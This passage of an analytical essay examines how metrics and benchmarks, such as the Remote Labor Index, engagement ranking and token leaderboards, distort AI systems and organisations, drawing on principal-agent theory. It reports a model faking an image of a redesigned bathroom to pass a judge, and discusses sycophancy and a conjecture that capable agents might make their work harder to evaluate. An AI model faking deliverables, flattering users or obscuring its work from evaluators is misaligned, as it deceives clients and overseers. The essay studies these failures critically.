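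An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, then produces the finished work. Three people compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They keep 230 projects private, which makes leaks less likely.

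In October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many deliveries failed for basic reasons, such as corrupt files or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model passed 41.3%, or about 99 projects, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

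Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more resources. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. But these resources probably explain only a small part of the rise, because a model that had much of the extra time and software by early 2026 still scored only about 4%.

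The index therefore shows that AI agents can now complete many more self-contained creative and technical projects to a standard clients would accept, but not that AI can do 41% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, and their projects cover only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance marketplace they mainly drew from. The briefs also contain everything the agent needs, whereas employees often have to find out what their manager wants. Brand and Burnham expected high scores to mean people would delegate more tasks, not that whole jobs would disappear.

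Two later studies fit that prediction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her own employer, the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI's study covers what clients pay for, which depends on much more than what AI can do, so it doesn't contradict the index.

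A 41% pass rate is also less useful than it sounds. A client who hands over ten projects can expect about four acceptable results, but has to work out which four. The graders needed 11 minutes on average to judge the work, even with a professional's finished version to compare against.

Replacing the graders with software would make the index cheaper but less reliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about 3% of earlier models' work overall, the same share as human graders. It then passed 17.9% of work by the newer GPT-5.5, while people accepted only 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its actual 3D model was crude, but a judge would notice only by opening the file. The AI judge badly overstated what the newer models could do, but it still ranked models in nearly the right order,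 so it could help people compare them.

Developers now publish their scores on the index when they launch a model, which gives them a reason to train on projects similar to the test projects. Keeping them private does not prevent such training.

### When a score decides what a developer may release

Benchmark scores also affect decisions about safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as "a key component" of a risk level in the company's safety framework. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI said that such results still informed its decisions about safety and deployment.

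Developers have two opposing incentives, because a high coding score attracts customers but a low score on a dangerous ability makes a model easier to approve. The same fault in a test can therefore be harmless for one purpose and serious for the other. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less useful and less dangerous than it is. Leaked answers make it look more useful and more dangerous than it is.

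Developers don't have to rely on scores alone. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Benchmark results can also affect a developer's legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and benchmark results are among the criteria it considers. A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to report modest scores.

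A developer can understate a model's capabilities without falsifying anything, since a model given little time, few tools and a small budget will usually score lower. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents generous resources to avoid understating what they could do. A regulator who sees a low score needs to know whether the developer made the same effort.

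## What do metrics do to organisations that use AI?

An organisation that has bought an AI system needs a way to tell whether the system is helping. Metrics can shift the organisation's priorities in four steps. Managers choose a number that is easy to collect. The AI system, the staff or both work to raise it. Work that doesn't affect the number loses money and attention. Eventually managers treat the number as the goal and stop looking for what it leaves out.

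Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer enquiries a week and tracks the share that its chatbot closes without human help. At first the chatbot closes 500 and solves 450 of them, while staff solve 475 of the other 500. The chatbot's team then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find. The chatbot now closes 800 enquiries but solves only 560, and staff solve 190 of the other 200. The metric has risen from 50% to 80%, but the share of enquiries solved has fallen from 92.5% to 75%. Because fewer enquiries reach the support staff, the company cuts their numbers. Those staff were the most likely to hear from customers whose problems the chatbot had closed without solving, so fewer people can now correct any manager who reports that the chatbot "solves" 80% of enquiries.

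*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how English hospitals responded in the 2000s to targets for emergency department waiting times. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. Some made patients queue in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly.

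### Mistaking the number for the goal

The fourth step is *surrogation*, a term Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced in *Lost in Translation* for managers acting as though a measure were the thing it is supposed to represent. For example, a manager responsible for satisfying customers may start to treat the satisfaction survey score as satisfaction itself. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people were more prone to this when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

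In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 people online to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by choosing one of nine ways to treat the water. All nine met the safety standard, but the cheaper ones left more microorganisms in the water, which could harm very old, very young or ill people. Half the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half received a fifth of the savings, converted at a set rate. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers meant greater savings and more microorganisms, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with pay linked to savings. Whether participants were told that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

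The effect is large, about one standard deviation, but it isn't clear evidence of surrogation. The people who chose cheaper treatments earned more by doing so, and may have understood that low costs and clean water are different things. A better test is whether people still favour the measure when it no longer pays. In Choi, Hecht and Tayler's experiments they did, even when maximising the measure cost them money.

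The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Changing what people are paid for should reduce gaming, but may not help managers who have forgotten what the number stands for. Both problems may have occurred at the American bank Wells Fargo. Managers there used cross-selling, the sale of extra products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term relationships. Under heavy pressure to raise it, staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The staff surely knew that a fake account was not a relationship, but the managers had let the metric replace the strategy of building long-term relationships.

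### Engagement and what users want

Social media companies want users to value what they see, but it is much easier to record what users do. In 2012, Google said it treated longer viewing on YouTube as a sign that people were happier with the videos they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argues that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who believe that other media are lying to them watch more YouTube. This is plausible, but later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for such videos.

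In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 to separate the effect of a ranking system from users' own choices. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or otherwise engage with them. The researchers collected the first ten tweets this system would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated both sets in random order, without seeing which set a tweet came from. The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

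| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average engagement-ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the recent tweets.

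Twitter's internal experiments had shown that engagement ranking achieved its aim, increasing the time people spent on the site. Users also liked the selected tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the political ones less, which an average over all tweets would have hidden. The metric therefore favoured tweets that users liked less in the category most likely to cause trouble.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What users say they want is therefore also a flawed measure, although the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and a platform with millions might find some that are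 both civil and from the other side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds the participants put together themselves contained about as much news from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed. It also found that feeds based on stated preferences had less in common with the engagement feed than a random feed did.

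The Twitter study compared the two timelines at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The harm to people's views of the other side may also not last. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram measured political hostility between two weeks and three months after it began, and found no significant effect from the ranking. Neither study could detect a slower effect, in which writers learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. Their posts would make the chronological timeline angrier too, so comparing the two timelines would understate the harm.

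### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

A metric can also be wrong before anyone optimises for it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a 2017 study of a model that used medical records to predict strokes. Its best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which is a plausible cause of a stroke. The records showed who had received a stroke diagnosis, which depends on who goes to the doctor, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of healthcare.

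Two years later, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault in a commercial algorithm that helped to decide which patients got extra care. Their study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large American teaching hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme that offered extra nurses and appointments. The score was supposed to reflect medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

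The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients from both groups, the Black share of those who automatically qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

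The researchers then trained models on the same data and changed only the *label*, the quantity the model learns to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the algorithm's maker and found that a label combining health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

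The damage came from choosing a convenient number, cost, to stand for need. Strictly speaking this isn't Goodhart's law, because the hospital wasn't trying to raise anybody's costs and the link between cost and need did not weaken under pressure. Managers could easily have missed the problem, because the algorithm was good at what they had asked it to do. After the study appeared, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, the parent company of the algorithm's maker, to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. A federal rule issued in 2024 required healthcare organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by such tools.

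### Scoring teachers and essays

School authorities in the United States have judged teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improve. Some teachers and principals responded by altering answers, which can harm honest colleagues. Suppose a class should have scored 60, but its teacher raised the result to 75. The next year's teacher may raise the pupils' true score to 66, but their recorded score will still fall by nine points. Thomas and Uminsky point to a case of this kind, in which a scoring system led to the dismissal of a teacher whom others had described as creative and motivating. Dismissing such teachers and keeping those who cheat gradually makes the workforce worse, even if most staff never game the metric.

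By 2020, at least 22 American states used essay-marking software that looked mainly at features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. These features are associated with good writing in ordinary essays, but computer-generated nonsense full of sophisticated words also scored well. The software gave students from mainland China higher marks than expert human markers did, possibly because some had memorised impressive passages. It couldn't assess creativity or whether an argument made sense, so a school that taught students to score well on it would have had little reason to spend time on either. Language models can now assess much more of an essay than this software could, but they can also write essays to suit a marker.

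### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

In early 2026, some technology companies began ranking employees by how many tokens AI systems read or wrote for them. People called the resulting behaviour "tokenmaxxing". Customers usually pay AI developers by the token, so the metric measures a cost.

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard of AI token use called Claudeonomics. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Over 30 days the dashboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The top user's total was 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average and equal to more than 100,000 tokens every second for 30 days. Much of it was probably text that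 agents reread at each step, but no person could have checked more than a tiny part of what the agents produced.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimates that Meta's usage would have cost $900 million at list prices, and perhaps over $100 million with a discount. The dashboard went offline two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee had decided to take it down and the company had not asked for this. But Meta also had an official dashboard for software engineers and had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

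Amazon had a similar ranking, Kirorank, and a target for four in five of its developers to use AI every week, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. Employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon had told employees their usage would not count in performance reviews, but that several feared managers were watching it anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Promising staff that a metric won't count may therefore do little to reduce the pressure if they have other reasons to think it will.

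Amazon closed the Kirorank leaderboard on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. The company told staff that Kirorank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that it had created extra costs and told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, a spokesperson said that employees had created it as a trial and that it was never an approved tool. These accounts could all be true, but they don't show how much of the usage was pointless, and the press reports rely on a small number of employees.

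Managers can set a target for the share of code that AI writes. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in September 2025 that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than 50% by October. He added that people needed to review and understand the code. An engineer could raise this share by letting AI write long-winded or unnecessary code.

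Such usage targets could make sense for a few months, while staff find out what the tools are good for, but after that more usage may only increase the company's bills. A long-serving Meta engineer told the Pragmatic Engineer that the real aim of the leaderboard was probably to get people to use more AI, in which case it worked. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, thinks most people won't change how they work without an incentive, although he also called Amazon's ranking unhealthy.

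Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, offered stronger support for heavy use. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. But one engineer picked for being the best is poor evidence about everyone else. Skilled engineers may use many tokens because they have many good ideas to try. Making other people use as many would not give them those ideas, which is the causal kind of Goodhart's law.

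By the summer, companies had begun to worry about cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a consultant at Bain whose large clients had seen token costs double almost every other month. A company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T limited employees' use of AI. Not every company set limits. One executive, who estimated that spending had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, that the company didn't want people to stop using AI. A limit avoids rewarding waste, but it restricts useful work as well as pointless work.

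Scott Wu, the head of Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, thinks companies got "carried away" with token leaderboards and should measure what employees produce (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). This is better than measuring how many tokens they use, but output metrics have a problem too, because AI makes many kinds of output very easy to produce.

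### When AI makes the counted thing cheap

The number of papers a researcher writes has been a rough guide to how much research they have done, mainly because papers took a lot of work to write. If AI can produce a passable paper in an afternoon, a hiring committee can learn much less from the count. This can happen even if nobody changes the rules or puts more weight on the number.

Suppose a website where scientists post papers before peer review responds to a flood of AI-written submissions by limiting each person to two papers a month. The total may keep rising, because the limit doesn't stop more people from submitting. That wouldn't prove the limit had failed, since submissions might have risen even more without it. But the limit also restricts a careful researcher with three good papers and not a careless one with two bad ones.

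In music streaming, too, upload and stream counts can both overstate how much people listen to AI-generated music. Deezer has reported that a large and growing share of the tracks it receives are fully AI-generated. These tracks made up only 1 to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If that fraud rate still applied, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

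Streaming services pay for music largely according to how often people play it. A fraudster can upload thousands of AI tracks and have software play each one a modest number of times, which attracts less attention than millions of plays of a single song. Cheap tracks therefore make it easier to fake plays, which take money from a pool shared with other musicians. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. This limits how many listeners come across them by accident, but a fraudster's software can play them without recommendations.

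### Does judgement do better?

These problems are not a reason to stop measuring, because a manager who judges staff or AI systems by impression also relies on a proxy, and one that is harder to check. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a formula or statistical table. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16%. The studies could make this comparison only where somebody recorded what happened, so they are weak evidence about goals that nobody can measure. Also, nobody was trying to game most of the formulas.

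Metrics can improve results even when people know the metrics matter. Akinyele cites an experiment in which paying tree planters for each tree instead of a fixed wage raised output by about 20%. An employer can easily count the planted trees and inspect a sample to check that they were planted properly.

Targets have also worked in hospitals. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England, which set strict targets for how long patients waited for planned treatment, with Scotland, which did not. The targets reduced waiting times without apparent harm to other aspects of care. This is consistent with the gaming in emergency departments, because the targets were different and a system can improve overall while some hospitals cheat. But it shows that unmeasured work doesn't always suffer. It may help that patients want shorter waits for their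 own sake, whereas nobody at Amazon or Meta needed a higher token count.

Thomas and Uminsky also want to keep metrics, but to use several at once and combine them with people's own accounts. The health-cost algorithm is a good argument for this. Doctors at the hospital could use their own judgement about which patients to enrol, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the racial gap. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap's full extent by counting chronic illnesses, a second metric already in the hospital's records.

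## Why would a general-purpose system need so many more metrics?

One extra metric was enough to expose the fault in the health-cost algorithm, which had a single job. A system with many jobs may need far more. The argument that generality makes Goodhart's law worse runs as follows:

1. The more purposes a system has, the more qualities people care about in its work.
2. Metrics take money and expert time, and nobody can write one for a use that nobody has thought of. Coverage, the share of those qualities that some metric registers, therefore falls as purposes multiply.
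3. Training and selection push behaviour towards the measured qualities, at the expense of the rest.
4. Developers also have to combine the metrics they do have, and each new one makes the right combination harder to find.

A chess program is doing well if it wins. Its makers can play it against other programs thousands of times and turn the results into one rating, which leaves out very little.

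A triage tool sorts patients by how urgently they need care. A hospital would want to know how many emergencies the tool misses, how many mild cases it marks as urgent, whether either error is more common in some groups of patients, and whether nurses follow its advice. Staff who know the job could probably list most of the important measures in an afternoon.

A general assistant may get a question about chest pain, then one about a contract, then one about a child's homework. Health conversations alone require many criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists the seven themes of HealthBench, a benchmark of such conversations, including emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and calls the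 cost of such expert work prohibitive. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, has 75,000 criteria for 2,500 cases. For office work, *OfficeTown* (2026) began with 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks in eight professional fields. Its 71 experts recommended 3,842 changes, about one for every eight criteria.

These counts exaggerate the number of separate qualities, because many criteria apply the same idea to different cases. *Health-SCORE* condensed the criteria for one HealthBench theme into 29 general ones. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, sorts its 4,014 criteria into seven dimensions, such as factual accuracy and presentation. The number of qualities a general assistant has therefore depends partly on how finely people divide them.

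### Paying for one task out of several

The third step comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and teachers who spend more time on basic skills have less time for the rest.

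Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how that time is split between basic skills and curiosity. The value of the teaching is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so it is zero if the teacher neglects either. With a fixed salary, the school can ask for 20 hours of each, worth 400. Any bonus for test scores, however small, makes basic skills the better-paid use of every hour. The teacher may now work 45 hours, but will spend them all on basic skills, so the value falls to zero.

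These figures are invented, but Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result. If a worker can shift attention freely between two tasks, and one of them is vital but can't be measured, fixed pay is best, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

Less extreme cases call for a weaker bonus, not for none:

best bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × *k*) / (1 + risk term)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *k* is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. The risk term is larger when the metric is noisy and the employee dislikes uncertain pay. The formula applies when the employee does some of both tasks under the best arrangement.

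If B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and there is no noise, an employer who ignored the second task would set the bonus at 10. If each extra hour of measured work displaces 0.3 hours of unmeasured work (*k* = 0.3), the best bonus is 7. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best bonus is 2. If the unmeasured work is also worth 15 instead of 10, the best bonus is −2, so the employer should discourage the measured task. *k* can be negative, because practice at one task can make the other easier. With B₂ back at 10 and *k* = −0.2, the best bonus is 12.

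Some evidence from business fits the model. In the American electronics industry, firms chose between employing their own salespeople and using independent representatives, who typically work on commission. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own. Other cases have rival explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that home-renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time because homeowners can't specify quality well enough to protect it, but they acknowledge that the reason may instead be that homeowners keep changing the plans.

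Fixed pay works only because the teacher is willing to do some of the unmeasured work anyway. The nearest equivalent to that willingness in a language model is the behaviour it learned from pretraining and from examples of good answers. Weaker reinforcement learning leaves more of that behaviour in place, which is another reason for a developer to optimise less hard than it could.

The model also implies that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another. The employer can then offer strong incentives for the first job without damaging the second. A general-purpose system combines the two kinds of work, since a single set of parameters handles both programming, which has automatic tests, and giving advice, which does not. Whether training on programming makes the advice worse depends on the value of *k*, which the theory doesn't specify.

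A metric can also misdirect effort within a single task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying for something other than the employer's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even when the employee doesn't mind risk. What matters is whether an action that raises the metric also raises the value. Consider a garage that pays mechanics for each repair. Repairs go with value overall, but an unnecessary repair adds as much to the count as a necessary one. Suppose that half the cars need work, that mechanics know which, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. The best payment per repair is then half of what a needed repair is worth, and it achieves half of the possible gain. (The garage calculation is not in Baker's paper.)

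### Why nobody can write the full list

Measuring everything would avoid these problems, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this to writing a complete contract, which would state what each party owes in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers gave up on such contracts long ago. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

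Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for the same reasons contracts are. People can't foresee every situation, and specifying all the ones they do foresee takes too much work. Courts can't enforce terms about things they can't verify, and developers can't reward qualities that they don't know how to train a system to recognise. People also leave some gaps deliberately, in both contracts and rewards, because they expect to know more later and plan to revise. Only these deliberate gaps are likely to close by themselves. Adding purposes to a system leaves more situations unforeseen and more that take too much work to specify.

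They also apply the multitask model directly to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for letting other drivers merge. The developer may do best to reward quick arrival less strongly, so that the weaker signal about cooperation still affects how the car drives.

But incomplete contracts usually work. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult outside norms, since nobody could write all of those norms into a reward either. Language models have since learned a good deal about such norms from text. To the extent that they act on this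 knowledge, they may not neglect qualities that nobody measures.

### What partial coverage is worth

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example, which adds up four attributes and limits the sum of their squares, can be used to quantify coverage. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, extends the example to *L* attributes, of which the metrics measure *J*.

Call the limit on the sum of squares *R*². The best way to use it is to raise all *L* attributes to *R*/√*L*, for a total of *R*√*L*. A system that optimises only the *J* measured attributes raises each of them to *R*/√*J* and leaves the rest at zero, for a total of *R*√*J*. The share of the best achievable value is therefore

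√*J* / √*L* = √(*J*/*L*)

| Attributes measured | Share of the best achievable value |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 71% |
| 2 of 100 | 14% |
| 10 of 100 | 32% |
| 50 of 100 | 71% |
| 81 of 100 | 90% |

Two metrics that work fairly well for a narrow system would work badly for a very broad one. To keep 90% of the value, developers would need to measure 81% of the attributes, however many there are. If a system delivered half of the achievable value before it was optimised, optimising fewer than a quarter of the attributes would make it worse.

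However, measuring two of four purposes gives the same result as measuring 50 of 100. In this model, adding purposes does harm only if the share being measured falls, so the argument depends on whether developers can add metrics as fast as they add purposes.

The calculation assumes that every attribute matters equally, that they all compete for one budget, that each metric is accurate, and that the system optimises completely. Changing the first assumption makes a large difference, because with unequal weights the fraction under the square root becomes the measured attributes' share of the *squared* weights. If ten attributes out of 100 matter ten times as much as each of the others, measuring just those ten keeps 96% of the value. If the attributes don't compete, the measured ones can improve without any loss to the rest. Errors in the metrics would increase the loss, as would a resource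 limit that let attributes fall far below zero.

### Does coverage fall as tools are added?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that coverage must fall for AI agents. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of work has several dimensions.
2. Evaluation registers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
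4. The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
5. When the agent has *T* tools, the number of dimensions is at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

In their model, the agent acts as if it gave each quality a weight that mixes the evaluation's with people's own. The mixing number λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher λ means that the evaluation has more influence. The *distortion index* is the agent's weight for a quality divided by the weight people give it:

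index for a measured quality = λ × (reward weight / true weight) + (1 − λ)

index for an unmeasured quality = 1 − λ

Suppose λ is 0.8. People give accuracy a weight of 1 and pleasing the user a weight of 0.5, but the raters had trouble telling correct answers from agreeable ones, so the reward swaps the two weights. The index is then 0.6 for accuracy, 1.8 for pleasing the user and 0.2 for any unmeasured quality, so the model predicts that the AI system will flatter users.

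Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang put the threshold at 1, which can't be quite right, because the agent would still spend its whole budget if every index were below 1. They also say that developers can calculate the index before release. A developer can often extract the reward weights from a reward model, but the true weights have to come from people, who can't give a weight to a quality that nobody has thought of.

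The first four axioms are enough to prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should and normally get less, and that the result falls short of the best possible. This applies equally to a narrow system with two qualities and one metric, so these axioms alone don't show whether generality makes the problem worse.

That comes from the fifth axiom. The number of pairs of tools grows with the square of the number of tools, so if the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of pairs it covers falls towards zero. The figures below are not from the paper, and they assume that developers have the budget for two metrics per tool.

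| Tools | Qualities if a fifth of pairs interact | Coverage | Qualities if each tool interacts with five others | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 100% | 35 | 57% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 18% | 350 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 2% | 3,500 | 57% |

The result depends on which of the two cases holds. The axiom requires each new tool to interact with a fixed share of all existing tools. Wang and Huang defend it by saying that combining tools would be pointless if none of them interacted. That rules out zero interactions, but not the case on the right, where each tool interacts with a handful of others. For example, a calendar has much more to do with email than with protein-folding software. They also assume that evaluation budgets grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of tools. That is plausible for metrics that experts write by hand, but the paper has no data on how fast either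 interactions or budgets grow.

Falling coverage also doesn't guarantee growing distortion. The paper's last step is that distortion eventually exceeds any given level, which requires distortion to rise whenever coverage falls. The paper cites its first theorem for this, but that theorem proves only that there is some loss. The table below gives the share of the best achievable value when all qualities matter equally and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. (These figures are not in the paper either.)

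| Coverage | Only the metrics matter (λ = 1) | λ = 0.9, same reward for each measured quality | λ = 0.9, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 77% | 74% |
| 10% | 32% | 58% | 35% |
| 1% | 10% | 77% | 11% |

When λ is 1, the value is the square root of coverage, as before. In the next column, the agent gives every quality a little weight, and the reward for each measured quality is the same regardless of how many are measured. The loss is then largest at around 9% coverage. It is smaller at lower coverage because a metric for one quality in a hundred takes only about half of the agent's effort, and the rest stays spread over the other 99. If developers instead concentrate a fixed amount of reward on whatever they can measure, the value keeps falling as coverage falls. That is probably closer to practice, since a developer with one good test has little reason to train less than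 it would with fifty.

A single overall judgement can, in principle, cover every quality at once. Wang and Huang argue that a single score has close to zero coverage because it is only one dimension of feedback, but this confuses how many numbers an evaluation produces with how many qualities affect them. A score that gave every quality its correct weight would still be a single number, and an agent that raised it would be doing exactly what people wanted. The Remote Labor Index uses overall verdicts because detailed rubrics let poor work through. The weakness of such verdicts is that a judge can overlook things, as the AI judge did with the faked bathroom picture.

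Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would begin to spend effort making its work harder to evaluate. Their main theory predicts that giving the same model more tools will make its work worse on qualities that nobody measures, and this prediction is easier to test.

### Choosing the weights

Even if developers had a metric for every quality, they would still have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. With *k* metrics there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which means 45 pairs for ten metrics and 435 for the 30 criteria that *ClinConsensus* applies to each case.

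With fixed weights, not every pair has to be compared directly. If accuracy is worth twice as much as tone, and tone twice as much as brevity, then accuracy is worth four times as much as brevity. So *k* − 1 comparisons can settle all the pairs, provided that people's judgements are consistent and the trade-offs stay the same from one situation to the next.

Many rubrics give every criterion the same weight, which is still a decision about how much each one matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times, so the less informative answer scores higher.

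Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time, check the comparisons for contradictions and calculate weights from them. On six sets of paired answers, equal weights picked the better answer 58% to 81% of the time. The new weights added 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, although this gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose some settings separately for each set. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once did worse than equal weights on two of the six sets. The best method was still wrong 18% to 39% of the time, so most of the errors had causes other than the weighting, such as missing criteria or mistakes in checking them.

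The method compares each pair in both orders, so it needs *k*(*k* − 1) queries per round, or 870 for 30 criteria.
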